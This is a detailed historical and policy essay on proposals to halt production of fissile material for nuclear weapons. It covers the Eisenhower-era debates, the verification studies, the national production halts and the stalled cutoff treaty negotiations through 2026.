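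On 18 March, Philip Farley sent Dulles a new policy in his *Memorandum From the Secretary of State's Special Assistant for Disarmament and Atomic Energy*. Under this policy, the United States could accept the cutoff without waiting for agreement on troops or surprise attack. Farley suggested offering it in two forms. The plants could keep running under inspection, or they could close, which would make inspection far simpler. If they closed, civilian users would draw on existing stocks or dismantled weapons. Either way, governments would transfer material from past production in "agreed equitable ratios", though Farley suggested no figures. The Atomic Energy Commission objected to closing the plants because, it said, peaceful uses at home and abroad would need most of them.

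Farley didn't expect the Soviet Union to accept the cutoff by itself, so he added an inducement in *Tabs A–E to Memorandum From Farley to John Foster Dulles*. If Moscow agreed to the cutoff and to wide inspection against surprise attack, both countries would reduce their forces to 1.8 million men, with no political conditions. The August package had made cuts of that size depend on political settlements.

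He also kept one link to nuclear tests. They would stop for three years from the start of 1959, and the United States would resume them underground if there was still no agreement on an inspected cutoff. Burr notes that neutral governments had already rejected tying the two together, and the link soon lost most of its force. The Soviet Union announced its own test suspension before the end of March. By December 1959 it had most of the test halt it wanted and was still making plutonium. Charles Coolidge, the lawyer studying arms control for Eisenhower, told the National Security Council that month that a test ban was "already half-way in force", according to the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 426th Meeting of the National Security Council*.

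### Britain's price

Farley expected all the main allies to support the cutoff strongly except Britain, which would probably want American weapons information and materials in return. British officials rejected the cutoff altogether when the State Department consulted them on 3 April. They said that even a temporary shutdown "could spell economic ruin for the UK" because the country was desperate for electric power. This concern had some basis, since the reactors that Britain had begun opening at Calder Hall in 1956 made both plutonium and electricity. But a month later, at a NATO meeting in Copenhagen, British officials said they could accept the cutoff if it had proper verification and if Washington would "provide us with the material needed to complete our weapons program". Burr thinks the weapons programme had been the more fundamental worry all along.

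Washington compensated Britain with weapon designs, fissile material and tritium. Congress amended the Atomic Energy Act in 1958 to allow more sharing of weapons information, chiefly with Britain, as the Office of the Historian's *Summary of Print Volume III* explains. In July the two governments signed a defence agreement on atomic energy, and extended it in 1959.

Even so, in June 1964 British officials told the Americans that they still could not support a cutoff, for "well known reasons". Burr takes this to mean that Britain still depended on American fissile material. The American terms of 1957 and 1962 would have restricted transfers between countries to non-weapons uses once the cutoff began. The 1958 agreement had compensated Britain for starting late, but it had also given Britain an American supply that a cutoff on these terms would have ended.

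### The debate of February 1960

Christian Herter, who became secretary of state in 1959, wanted to offer the cutoff and had hoped that Coolidge would recommend it. Coolidge told him in December that it would not achieve much. He said it needed a "very cumbersome" inspection system, in which inspectors would practically have to sit down with a plant manager and help him run the place. His report, in January 1960, listed the cutoff among measures that the United States should not negotiate for now, because the country needed more material to build up its nuclear forces.

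The Joint Chiefs agreed. In *Memorandum From Twining to Gates* (1960), their chairman, General Nathan Twining, told the new defence secretary, Thomas Gates, that ending production was not a "proper subject for negotiations". He argued that the United States should keep its lead in stockpiles until there had been large cuts in Communist armies and Soviet nuclear weapons, or until it could trust its security to an international force. He accused the State Department of judging proposals by how negotiable and popular they were instead of by their effect on American security. *Memorandum From Farley to Merchant* (1960) records that Gates forwarded the Chiefs' views to Herter on 17 February. The National Security Council met the next day.

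Gerard Smith, the State Department's head of policy planning, had given Herter arguments for a cutoff, including that the United States already had more than enough fissile material for its bombers to retaliate against a Soviet attack, and that a cutoff, combined with a ban on giving weapons away, would preserve an "atomic monopoly" over Communist China. At the meeting, Herter said the United States could negotiate the cutoff "now" because it would preserve the American lead, and that it was essential for stopping the spread of nuclear weapons.

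Gates and Twining answered that air-defence and anti-missile weapons required large amounts of fissile material. They also feared that if the United States offered a cutoff with strict inspection, world opinion could "force us into a moratorium" on production before any inspectors had arrived. The fear was reasonable, since something similar had just happened with nuclear testing.

Eisenhower sided with Herter. He called Gates's objections "one-sided and in a vacuum" because they left out the access to Soviet territory that inspection would bring. Twining had tried to preempt this argument by writing that no proposal should be made solely to gather intelligence, but Eisenhower also had other reasons. He told the meeting that "we can't go on the way we are", with arsenals growing and more countries becoming able to build the bomb. He thought the offer was sound whether or not Moscow accepted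 it, and he was willing to make it separately from any package.

The two sides were partly arguing about different weapons. Smith was probably right about retaliation, given the size of the stockpile, but Gates was worried about shooting down bombers and missiles, and having enough bombs to destroy Soviet cities would not help with that. A weakness in Herter's case was that the American lead made the cutoff attractive to Washington but also gave Moscow a reason to refuse it.

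Eisenhower wrote to Khrushchev a few weeks later proposing a cutoff as soon as effective inspection was operating. Khrushchev replied that a cutoff would not lessen the danger of nuclear war. Their Paris summit in May collapsed after Soviet forces shot down an American U-2 spy plane. In June the United States put the cutoff into the first stage of a broad disarmament plan. It did much the same in 1961 and 1962, so for several years it was willing in private to agree to a separate cutoff but mostly did not propose one in public.

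### The Joint Chiefs change their minds

In the spring of 1961, a panel under James Perkins complained that neither side in the 1960 debate had a study of what a cutoff would do to the military balance. The *Report of the Panel on the Cutoff of the Production of Fissionable Materials for Weapons*, published by the Office of the Historian, assumed that production would stop on 1 July 1963. The panel found that both countries' existing plans for nuclear weapons would soon require more material than they would have, but that the United States could still retaliate if it assigned 25 to 50 per cent of its stockpile to long-range weapons. On the panel's assumptions, these weapons would kill between 20 and 40 per cent of the Soviet population even after a large surprise attack on the United States.

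The Joint Chiefs, now under General Lyman Lemnitzer, produced the missing study on 21 July. They concluded that a cutoff "would not be disadvantageous", only seventeen months after Twining had said it was not a fit subject for negotiation. Twining had wanted to keep the American lead and assumed that more production would do that. The Chiefs reached a different conclusion largely because they considered what the Soviet Union would do with the extra years of production. Burr quotes their warning that, without a cutoff, the Soviets might "close the tactical nuclear weapons gap" and largely cancel the Western advantage in a war in Europe.

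The Chiefs attached four conditions: effective verification, freedom for both countries to modernize their existing weapons, the exclusion of tritium from the agreement, and an effective ban on nuclear tests. They assumed that the informal halt in testing would continue, and said that their results would no longer hold if the Soviet Union resumed tests, openly or in secret. The Soviet Union openly resumed testing on 1 September, six weeks after the Chiefs signed the study, but the United States kept offering the cutoff.

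### What inspectors could expect to catch

Coolidge opposed the cutoff, but an annex to his report was one of the first serious studies of how to verify one. It relied mainly on material accounting, backed by physical controls and by watching the process. According to Burr, the study estimated that inspectors would have a good chance of detecting diversions above 1 per cent of annual production and a poor chance below that. American plants made 68 tonnes of weapon-grade uranium-235 in 1960, so 1 per cent would have been 680 kg, enough for 27 simple bombs. With a staff of nearly 370 at the Oak Ridge diffusion plant in Tennessee, inspectors could establish "a reasonable basis for suspicion" even if only 0.5 per cent went missing.

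The Perkins panel's numbers look much more encouraging. The panel thought that 350 technical staff across the Soviet Union and 100 elsewhere could give high confidence that annual Soviet cheating stayed below about 2 per cent of the 1963 stockpile.

| | Coolidge annex, 1960 | Perkins panel, 1961 |
|---|---|---|
| Area covered by the staff estimate | The world, by 1968 | The Soviet Union |
| Staff | 13,000, including 3,000 scientists and technicians | 450 technical staff, 350 of them in the Soviet Union |
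| Annual cost | Not given | $10 million |
| Limit of detection | 1% of a year's production | 2% of the 1963 stockpile each year |

The staff estimates differ partly because the studies counted different things. The figure of 13,000, which the Coolidge annex took from another study, covered the whole world and included support staff. The Perkins panel counted only technical people and said that inspecting the United States and Britain as well would roughly triple its figures. Tripled, its estimate is about 1,350 people, a little under half of the 3,000 scientists and technicians included in the 13,000.

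The gap between the two detection limits, 1 per cent and 2 per cent, is larger than it looks because the first is a share of annual production and the second a share of the stock. Suppose a country has 100 tonnes of highly enriched uranium, probably close to the Soviet stock in 1963, and makes 20 tonnes a year. One per cent of its production is 200 kg, enough for eight bombs. Two per cent of its stock is 2 tonnes, enough for 80. The second limit, Perkins's, had to be looser because it allowed for secret plants as well as theft from declared ones, but in this example it is ten times as loose.

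The panel considered this a "relatively small military risk". Eighty extra bombs a year would matter little to a country that already had material for 4,000, or to an opponent with several times as many. That judgement depended on both stockpiles staying large. If transfers cut the stock in the example to 25 tonnes, the same 2 tonnes of cheating would add 8 per cent a year instead of 2. The panel had studied only the cutoff, and warned that anyone linking it to stockpile reductions would have to re-examine the question.

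### Secret plants

Accounting can't reveal an undeclared plant. A secret reactor as powerful as the first one at Hanford would make about 80 kg of plutonium a year, enough for 13 bombs of the Nagasaki type. For the Soviet Union, that would have added 2 per cent a year to the 4 tonnes or so it had made by April 1959. The same reactor would have made a country with no bombs a nuclear power within months. The cutoff was supposed to stop such countries as well, so the main danger was small hidden plants in places where inspectors had the least reason to look.

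The Perkins panel wanted a limited number of "peremptory inspections", which the host government could not refuse, at sites where inspectors suspected secret work. It called this access "indispensable" and expected American intelligence to do much of the searching. The Coolidge annex had identified other gaps. The new gas centrifuges would be easier to hide than diffusion plants, governments could use ships' reactors to make plutonium, and a plant manager could vary the process to confuse the accounts.

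The Perkins panel acknowledged that access could hurt the United States too, by giving away American advantages in production technology, although it would also improve American intelligence. In March 1962 officials still had no specific proposal for finding secret plants. Arthur Barber, a Pentagon official, suggested in 1963 that the major nuclear powers inspect each other and leave the search in smaller countries to a body like the IAEA.

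The United States made its first detailed public proposal on 25 June 1964, at the Eighteen Nation Disarmament Committee in Geneva. It was designed to avoid what the American ambassador Clare Timberlake called "excess intrusion". Inspectors would have complete access to the reprocessing plants that extract plutonium, and reactors would come under IAEA inspection or something similar. But inspectors would stay outside uranium enrichment plants, where they would measure the electricity and uranium going in and compare them with the operator's declared output. They would also make a limited number of inspections at undeclared sites.

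A diffusion plant's electricity use gives a fair idea of how much uranium it can enrich, because the pumps use so much power. But the estimate depends on the plant's efficiency, which inspectors at the fence would have had to guess. If the machinery was 5 per cent more efficient than they thought, the owner could have made a good deal of extra enriched uranium without raising suspicion. The Coolidge annex had called for 370 people at one such plant to catch a loss a tenth that size. The 1964 proposal would have been easier for both governments to accept, but inspectors would have detected less under it.

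### Larger transfers and Tsarapkin's objection

In 1957 Stassen had used a total of 200 kg to illustrate transfers. On 16 August 1960 Henry Cabot Lodge, the American ambassador to the United Nations, offered to set aside 30,000 kg of uranium-235 for peaceful uses if the Soviet Union did the same. By March 1962 officials were willing to consider up to 50,000 kg.

The offers grew larger but no fairer. On current rough production estimates, 30,000 kg would have been about a tenth of the US stock of weapon-grade uranium in August 1960 and well over half of the Soviet one. Eisenhower also told the UN General Assembly that the two countries could match each other in shutting down major plants. This had the same flaw, because the country with fewer plants would lose a larger share of its capacity with each shutdown.

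In February 1964, Semyon Tsarapkin, who led the Soviet delegation in Geneva, asked William Foster, the head of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, why Moscow should accept a cutoff when the Americans had been producing fissile material for five years longer. Foster replied that the United States had offered to transfer more material than it would ask the Soviet Union to transfer. By then the Americans had moved away from equal shares, and their later proposals used a ratio of 60 to 40.

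Foster's reply did not answer the objection. Transfers at 60 to 40 would still have widened the American lead, because the United States had far more than one and a half times the Soviet stock. Burr found no response from Tsarapkin in the American cable.

Tsarapkin's explanation was not quite right either, because the first five years of American production amounted to little. As late as 1952 the United States made only 3.9 tonnes of uranium-235, and most of its lead came from the enormous plants it opened after that. The Soviet Union was building large plants too, so it needed several more years of production, which a cutoff would have prevented. Britain had made a similar complaint about starting late, and the United States had met it by supplying material, but it was not going to do the same for the Soviet Union.

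Lyndon Johnson, who became president in November 1963, had also proposed freezing the number of long-range missiles and bombers. The Soviet Union was behind in those as well, and the proposal led to no agreement.

### Cutting production without a treaty

The two governments did cut production in 1964, but without inspectors or a signed agreement. Johnson told Congress in January that he was cutting enriched uranium production by a quarter and closing four plutonium reactors. On 20 April he and Khrushchev both announced further cuts. Johnson's new cuts would bring the total reduction over four years to 40 per cent for enriched uranium and 20 per cent for plutonium. Khrushchev said the Soviet Union would stop building two large plutonium reactors and substantially reduce its production of uranium-235 for weapons over the next several years. Britain announced the following day that it was winding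 down its own military production.

These promises avoided the obstacles that had blocked the cutoff. Neither government had to admit inspectors, reveal its stock or accept a permanent limit, and either could reverse its decision, but nobody could check whether the promises were kept. The United States stopped making highly enriched uranium for weapons that year. The Soviet Union continued until 1988, and Podvig's estimates imply that it made most of its highly enriched uranium after Khrushchev's announcement, so his reduction must have been small or short-lived.

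The American halt also weakened the later offers. Because the United States had already stopped producing uranium for weapons, a cutoff after 1964 would have required it to give up only new plutonium. The Soviet Union would have had to stop producing both, with no new American concession in return for stopping uranium.

### Why American interest faded

Barber argued in 1963 that the Soviets might accept a cutoff because they "must realize" that they could not overcome the American advantage in fissile material in that decade, or probably the next. By October 1965 the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency thought the Soviets could catch up during the 1970s. It also doubted that France or China would sign. China had tested its first bomb the year before, so it was already too late for a cutoff to prevent one of the cases Smith and Herter had in mind.

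After governments signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968, the agency wanted Johnson to promote the cutoff again. The treaty obliged the nuclear powers to negotiate on disarmament, and a cutoff would have shown that the United States took that obligation seriously. Johnson turned the idea down. Glenn Seaborg, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, was no longer sure that the 1964 inspection plan was adequate. The Joint Chiefs said future needs were so uncertain that it was "impossible to rule out" a significant disadvantage to the United States.

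Richard Nixon's National Security Council discussed the cutoff on 15 March 1969. Smith, who now ran the arms control agency, said it was to the American advantage because the United States still had "quite an edge". General Earle Wheeler, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, questioned this, and Seaborg doubted that a cutoff was feasible soon, given what the Pentagon wanted to build. Nixon and his advisers agreed that they could not withdraw the earlier offers, including the 60 to 40 ratio. "Let it rest there," Nixon said. In April the United States proposed that the IAEA do all the inspecting, but soon afterwards the cutoff dropped off the American agenda.

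Seaborg later wrote that a cutoff had become "less advantageous, if advantageous at all", because the American lead in fissile material was shrinking rapidly. Burr gives much the same explanation. It fits the dates, but the reasoning is odd, because a country that is losing its lead ought to want a freeze before it loses more, as the Joint Chiefs had argued in 1961. Their later doubts make more sense if they had come to care less about the lead and more about having enough material for weapons they had not yet designed, because a freeze would limit how much they could build.

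If each government had cared only about the ratio, the two would never have wanted a cutoff at the same time, because whatever one gained by freezing early the other would have lost. A deal needed a shared benefit, such as saving money, keeping other countries from getting the bomb, or being satisfied that they had enough. In the early 1960s the United States was close to having enough and the Soviet Union was not. A Pentagon paper of November 1961 predicted that Moscow would refuse because it "has not yet met its stockpile requirements".

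The Soviet Union became interested in the cutoff about two decades later. Albright, Levi and von Hippel (1985) suggest that it had been unenthusiastic earlier because it had far fewer warheads than the United States, and point out that the two stockpiles were comparable by the 1980s. In 1982 Gromyko, still foreign minister, proposed that ending the production of fissile material for weapons could be one of the first stages of nuclear disarmament. The Federation of American Scientists (1985) welcomed this as a sign that the Soviet Union was finally interested in the old American idea. By then the Reagan administration was building up the American arsenal, and the Soviet Union now had reason to fear what the United States would do with more production.

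## Production halts and the stalled cutoff treaty, 1988 to 2026

The United States stopped making plutonium for weapons in 1988, although it had not accepted Gromyko's offer. Burr attributes the halt mainly to environmental problems at the plants. In 1983 the Reagan administration wanted to restart the L reactor at Savannah River, idle since 1968. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, sued over the reactor's safety and delayed the restart for two years. The reactor shut down again in 1988 and never reopened.

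George H. W. Bush's administration opposed a campaign for a formal moratorium on plutonium production. But on 13 July 1992, Bush announced that the United States would no longer produce fissile material for weapons. By then the country had not produced plutonium for weapons in four years or uranium for weapons in 28.

### Five halts without a treaty

The Soviet Union stopped making highly enriched uranium for weapons in 1988. Plutonium production took much longer to end because many of the reactors also supplied power to nearby towns. Nuclear Engineering International, a trade magazine, reports that operators at Seversk in Siberia closed three reactors between 1990 and 1992 but ran the last two until 2008. Russia's last production reactor, an underground one near Krasnoyarsk, closed in April 2010.

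Russia no longer needed this plutonium for weapons. In 1997 it agreed with the United States that whatever the reactors had made since the start of 1995 would stay out of weapons, and that American inspectors would monitor it. The agreement covers about 15 tonnes. It is probably the closest two governments have come to carrying out the bargain of 1957, since inspectors monitored the new material without counting older stocks. According to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *The 2025 update on fissile material stocks* (2026), the agreement was apparently still in force at the start of 2025, but it is doubtful that the Americans are still inspecting.

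Britain declared a moratorium in 1995. France followed in 1996 and decided at the same time to dismantle its plants, according to *Nuclear facilities and materials* (2015). China seems to have stopped making both materials by 1991 but has never promised not to start again. An American representative complained at a 2026 meeting that China was the only one of the five without a moratorium, according to the Pakistani research centre CISS (2026).

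The American reactors had stopped making weapons plutonium by 1988, and three of the five reactors at Seversk had closed by 1992. *Nuclear facilities and materials* therefore gives too much credit to a 1994 declaration by the United States and Russia when it attributes many of the reactor closures to it. Pollution and safety problems determined when the Americans stopped, but they would probably have found the money for new reactors if they had still needed plutonium. All five governments stopped when they had enough material for the arsenals they then planned. Cost is hard to separate from this, because closing a plant is an obvious way to save money once nobody needs what it makes.

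The table gives estimates for early 2024 from *Global stocks and production of fissile materials, 2024*, by Friess, Kütt and colleagues. It covers only material in weapons or available for them.

| | Highly enriched uranium (tonnes) | Production ended | Plutonium (tonnes) | Production ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 672 ± 120 | 1988 (for weapons) | 88 ± 8 | 2010 |
| United States | 361 | 1964 (for weapons) | 38.4 | 1988 |
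| France | 25 ± 6 | 1996 | 6 ± 1 | 1992 |
| Britain | 22 | 1962 | 3.2 | 1995 |
| China | 14 ± 3 | 1987–89 | 2.9 ± 0.6 | 1991 |
| Pakistan | 5.3 ± 1.5 | Continuing | 0.58 ± 0.2 | Continuing |
| Israel | 0.3 | Unknown | 0.86 ± 0.1 | Continuing |
| India | None for weapons | Continuing (for submarines) | 0.7 ± 0.16 | Continuing |
| North Korea | Uncertain | Uncertain | 0.04 | Continuing |

Russia and the United States hold about nine tenths of each material. Only the American and British figures are based on official data, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Fissile material stocks*. The margin of error for Russian uranium is nearly twice the combined known holdings of all the countries below the United States in the table.

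### Who is still producing

India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea have not stopped producing fissile material for weapons. The Hiroshima Organization for Global Peace's *Hiroshima Report 2026* (2026) notes that in September 2025 South Korea's unification minister said the North was running four enrichment plants and cited an estimate that it had up to two tonnes of highly enriched uranium. Independent estimates of the North's stock at the start of 2024 ranged from 300 to 1,700 kg.

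Outsiders are unsure how much plutonium Israel has, partly because its reactor at Dimona can also make tritium. Friess and colleagues assume that the reactor has made some of each since 1997. If it had made only plutonium, Israel's stock could be as high as 1,130 kg instead of 860 kg. The extra 270 kg would be enough for about 45 Nagasaki-type bombs.

Most analysts think China is not making new weapons material at present, but whether it is about to start is disputed. At 4 kg per warhead, China has enough plutonium for about 725 warheads, and the Pentagon expects it to build 1,500. In *China's Plutonium Production for Nuclear Weapons*, Albright, Burkhard and colleagues identify two likely sources for the additional plutonium. One is an old military reactor at Guangyuan, where satellite images show activity but do not establish whether the reactor is running. The other is the CFR-600, a new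 type of civilian power reactor at Xiapu on the coast. It is designed with a uranium blanket around its core that could produce 130 to 165 kg of very pure plutonium a year. At that rate, one reactor would need about 21 years to make the missing 3 tonnes, or about 12 years if its plutonium were blended with a poorer grade.

Russia supplies the fuel for China's first CFR-600 reactor on terms that prohibit military use. Rust, in *Is Russia helping China expand its nuclear weapons program*, therefore calls it misleading to say that Russia is fuelling China's weapons programme. Albright and colleagues in effect reply that the agreement names only the first of two reactors and that Moscow would have to enforce it. But the International Panel on Fissile Materials reports an industry source's claim that the second reactor also uses Russian fuel, which would probably bring it under similar restrictions.

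China's civilian reprocessing plants would matter more to a cutoff treaty. Zhang (2026), in *China has started operation of its demonstration reprocessing plant*, concludes from satellite images that a new plant in Gansu province had started operating by mid-2025. The images show steam rising from its boiler house chimneys, among other evidence. The plant can separate about 2 tonnes of plutonium a year, so in two years it could produce more than China's whole military stock. This "reactor-grade" plutonium is less convenient for weapons but will work in them. China stopped reporting its civilian stock after declaring 40.9 kg for the end of 2016, and Zhang thinks it may now have 4 or 5 tonnes.

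### A treaty without negotiations

In September 1993 President Clinton proposed turning these separate halts into a treaty. That December the UN General Assembly agreed without a vote to seek a "non-discriminatory" and verifiable ban on producing fissile material for weapons. The task went to the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, a successor to the committee where Timberlake had presented the American plan in 1964.

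Gerald Shannon, the Canadian ambassador there, spent more than a year asking governments what the treaty should cover, but they could not agree about existing stocks. His report of March 1995 proposed a negotiating committee whose mandate repeated the Assembly's words about production. The report added that this mandate "does not preclude any delegation from raising" past production for consideration. Diplomats call this the Shannon mandate. Governments on both sides of the dispute over stocks could accept it because it postponed the argument until the talks began. The American memorandum of January 1957 had put off the question in much the same way.

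In May 1995 the members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty called for negotiations on a cutoff treaty to start immediately. But the Conference on Disarmament works by consensus, so any member can block them. It set up a committee in August 1998, after India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons, but the committee met for only a few weeks. For most of the next decade China and Russia wanted parallel talks on weapons in space, which the United States resisted. The United States also changed its position on inspection. In 2006, as Burr notes, the George W. Bush administration offered a draft treaty with no verification, which would have taken effect once the five recognized nuclear powers joined.

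In May 2009 the Conference finally agreed on a programme of work that included the treaty, but Pakistan then stopped the Conference from carrying it out. Pakistan has opposed talks on a production-only treaty ever since. In 2013 Iraq's ambassador revived the Shannon mandate in a draft programme but did not put the draft up for adoption because it had so little chance of consensus, according to Fihn's *CD fails again* (2013).

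The General Assembly tried to make progress outside the Conference by setting up two groups of government experts, each with members from 25 countries. One met in 2014 and 2015 and the other in 2017 and 2018, and Pakistan stayed out of both. The groups examined definitions, verification and ways of handling stocks, but they had no power to negotiate and did not choose between the options.

Support has since weakened among the largest nuclear powers. In September 2025 the United States joined eleven other governments, the "Friends" of the treaty, in urging immediate negotiations "without any preconditions". Later that year the Assembly voted only to keep the treaty on its agenda. The Hiroshima Organization for Global Peace gives the result as 166 votes to 2, with 9 abstentions. Iran and Pakistan voted against, and the United States, Russia and China abstained. Russia had said in May that the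 idea was largely "obsolete", though it would take part in talks if others agreed to hold them. China still supports a treaty on the Shannon terms.

In May 2026 a conference to review the Non-Proliferation Treaty ended without agreement, as Dawn's *Nuclear non-proliferation, disarmament talks fail* (2026) reports. In August Pakistan took its turn as president of the Conference on Disarmament, and its Foreign Ministry promised consultations with other members in *Pakistan assumes presidency of the United Nations Conference on Disarmament* (2026). Negotiations on the cutoff treaty have still not begun.

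### What governments want done about old stocks

The FMCT Friends want to ban production without adding anything that would delay the ban. The *FMCT Friends Joint Ministerial Statement*, from Japan's Foreign Ministry, calls such a treaty a "significant practical contribution" to disarmament. The recognized nuclear powers have generally argued that they can reduce existing stocks more efficiently by negotiating among themselves.

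Many countries without nuclear weapons want the treaty to do more than ban new production. They gave up the right to make weapons material when they joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so a production ban would require nothing new of them or of the five powers that had already stopped making it. An Indonesian ambassador said that leaving out stocks would make the treaty "a mere non-proliferation measure". South Africa told the Conference that it was sceptical of a simple cutoff for similar reasons, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Japan assumes the CD presidency*.

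In 2008 the International Panel on Fissile Materials proposed a compromise, which Burr summarizes. Governments would leave the material in their weapons programmes uncounted, but would declare and open to inspection their civilian stocks, any military material they had called surplus, and the uranium they kept for submarines. The American drafts of May 1957 had similarly distinguished material inside weapons from material outside them. Based on figures for the start of 2025, the compromise would cover about three quarters of the world's separated plutonium but only about a ninth of its highly enriched uranium.

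Pakistan objects that a treaty banning only new production would make a temporary disadvantage permanent. At the General Assembly in October 2025, its delegation complained of proposals that are "cost-free" for their supporters but ignore the security needs of others. A year earlier, Ambassador Usman Iqbal Jadoon had called such a treaty a "non-starter" that would "perpetuate asymmetries", according to The Express Tribune's *Pakistan rejects fissile material ban* (2024). He said its supporters no longer needed to produce fissile material because they had already amassed tonnes more than they could use. Pakistan worries most about its disadvantage against India.

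The estimates give this objection mixed support. Pakistan's stocks are enough for about 350 weapons, at 4 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium each, while India's weapons plutonium is enough for about 175. But India also has about 10 tonnes of reactor-grade plutonium outside international inspection, enough for more than 1,200 weapons at 8 kg each. India intends to use it as fuel for a new reactor at Kalpakkam, which could produce weapon-grade plutonium. Pakistan also points out that since 2008 nuclear exporters have been free to sell India uranium for its power stations, which leaves more of India's own ore for bombs.

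So India's advantage lies mainly in civilian material it has already made. A ban on future production would leave that stock alone, but the panel's compromise would put it under inspection, which might meet Pakistan's most concrete worry without requiring anyone to count warheads. Pakistan has asked for more, however, and its plants keep running during the dispute. Burr compares Pakistan's position to the Soviet one in the 1960s and mentions that some analysts suspect China is content to hide behind it.

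A country with a large enough reserve of fissile material can observe a production moratorium for decades and still enlarge its arsenal. Recent decisions by the older nuclear powers have strengthened this case for counting existing stocks. The International Panel on Fissile Materials reports that France intends to make new weapons, if it needs them, from material it recovered when it reduced its arsenal in the 1990s. In May 2025 the United States ended its programme for diluting and burying surplus plutonium and offered the material to industry instead. That October Russia formally left an agreement under which it and the United States were each to dispose of surplus weapons plutonium.

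### How well anyone can count past production

Including stocks in a treaty would require a way to check them. Since the 1990s the United States has published the most complete accounts of any nuclear power. Its 1996 plutonium history listed 111.4 tonnes made or acquired over fifty years, of which 2.8 tonnes were unaccounted for. That is 2.5 per cent of the total, enough for more than 450 Nagasaki-type bombs. A later revision reduced the gap to 2.4 tonnes. Officials think most of it comes from material stuck in pipes and poor early estimates of reactor output, and there is no good evidence of large thefts.

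The 3-tonne gap in the uranium accounts was a much smaller share of production, but a far smaller loss can matter. According to the International Panel on Fissile Materials, the government is still debating whether as much as 300 kg of weapon-grade uranium went from an American naval fuel factory to Israel in the 1960s. That would have been about a tenth of the gap, and enough for a country's first ten bombs.

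The British accounts were worse. Even some of the surviving records lacked units, left out waste or omitted the uranium's enrichment level. An honest government may therefore be unable to give inspectors a complete history.

South Africa provides the best example of outsiders checking a country's declaration of past production. It made highly enriched uranium at a pilot plant from 1978 to 1990, built six bombs, took them apart and joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991. IAEA inspectors then spent about two years examining the plant's operating records and questioning staff. Their first calculations suggested that some uranium-235 might be missing. They narrowed the gap by studying the depleted uranium left over from enrichment, and in 1993 the agency concluded that the plant's possible output was consistent with what South Africa had declared. The agency treats such declarations as confidential,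 so it published no error range in kilograms.

South Africa's programme was small, and its government wanted the inspectors to succeed. A 5 per cent error in accounting for its uranium would have amounted to enough for one or two bombs. Five per cent of the American uranium now available for weapons is 18 tonnes, enough for about 720 bombs.

### Nuclear archaeology

"Nuclear archaeology" means working out past production from physical traces at the plants. The best-developed method uses the graphite blocks inside many plutonium reactors, which contain traces of boron. One form of boron, boron-10, absorbs neutrons easily and turns into other elements, while boron-11 barely changes. If R₀ is the original ratio of boron-10 to boron-11 and R is the ratio today, then

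R = R₀ × e^(−σΦ), so Φ = ln(R₀/R) / σ

Here Φ is the total number of neutrons that have passed through each square centimetre, and σ measures how readily boron-10 absorbs them. If the ratio has fallen to a quarter of its original value in one sample and to half in another, the first sample has had twice the exposure. Almost no boron-10 is left in a reactor that ran for many years, so analysts use elements that change more slowly, such as titanium. They then use a computer model of the reactor to estimate the exposure of the whole core from a limited number of samples, and to calculate how much plutonium it produced.

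The Soviet Union and Russia made about 130 tonnes of plutonium for weapons. The method's error of 3 to 7 per cent would come to between 4 and 9 tonnes if every reactor's estimate were off in the same direction. Diakov's margin of error, without any samples, was 8 tonnes. If the errors differed at random between Russia's 13 reactors, they would mostly cancel, and the total might be accurate to within about 2 tonnes, still enough for 500 weapons. The main advantage of the graphite is that a government cannot easily falsify it. In 2010, researchers were still adapting the method for reactors that use heavy water instead of graphite, including all five at Savannah River.

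The evidence for enriched uranium is much weaker. Analysts can test the cylinders of depleted uranium stored beside a plant to learn how old the contents are and whether they came from making weapon-grade material or ordinary reactor fuel. They can also reconstruct how the plant ran, as a 2014 study did for the French plant at Pierrelatte. It concluded that France had 6 to 10 tonnes of weapon-grade uranium, give or take 2. Friess and colleagues mention the study but keep 25 tonnes as their main estimate. The two figures differ by at least 15 tonnes, enough for 600 bombs.

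In 1957 these methods would have solved only part of the problem. For the Soviet plutonium made by April 1959, the error would have been equivalent to between 20 and 47 Nagasaki-type bombs. Two countries that were each keeping hundreds of weapons could have tolerated that error and based proportional transfers on the estimates. But the methods would have been much less useful for uranium, which made up most of the material on both sides. A reactor's graphite also shows only how much plutonium the reactor made, not where it went, so a government could still have hidden a reserve by exaggerating what it had used in tests or lost in waste.

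The access required would also have been greater than anything the Soviet Union refused in London. Inspectors need the reactor's design, samples from inside its core, each site's production records and entry to the waste stores. North Korea handed the United States about 18,000 pages of reactor records in 2008, and the International Panel on Fissile Materials considers a set that large very hard to forge consistently. The panel also hopes that insiders would report a hidden stock, since hundreds of people would have to help conceal it.

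Some of the evidence of past production is disappearing. By 2010 Britain and France had begun taking apart their main production reactors, and the United States was planning to dismantle eight of the nine at Hanford. It had also buried about 3 tonnes of plutonium in waste deep underground in New Mexico. It had offered to let the IAEA measure that plutonium first, but the agency did not take up the offer.

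## Other freezes that exempted what already existed

No fissile cutoff has come into force as a treaty, so nobody has seen how governments would behave under one. But governments have enforced other rules that limited new things and exempted old ones. Three lasted long enough to judge: a 1972 freeze on missile launchers, American air-pollution standards for new power plants, and the worldwide ban on making certain chemicals that destroy the ozone layer.

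A rule that exempts what already exists could lead owners to rush to build before it takes effect, or to keep exempt assets in use longer than they otherwise would. They might also improve whatever the rule leaves unlimited, as governments could have done under the cutoff by refabricating old bombs. If the exempt stock wears out, it should slowly shrink without anyone having to give it up.

### Missile launchers and multiple warheads

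Richard Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed the Interim Agreement on strategic offensive arms, a product of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), on 26 May 1972. According to the text that FAS reproduces, neither country could start building more silos or other fixed launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles after 1 July. They could add missile tubes on submarines only by dismantling older launchers. The freeze was to last five years, and the Department of State described it as "limited in scope and time", pending a fuller treaty.

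The freeze left the United States with 1,054 land-based launchers and 656 on submarines. The Soviet Union had about 1,600 land-based launchers and 740 on submarines, including those still under construction. The agreement gave no figure for land-based launchers. Neither country needed one, because silos are large and don't move, so each could count the other's by satellite, which it could never have done with plutonium.

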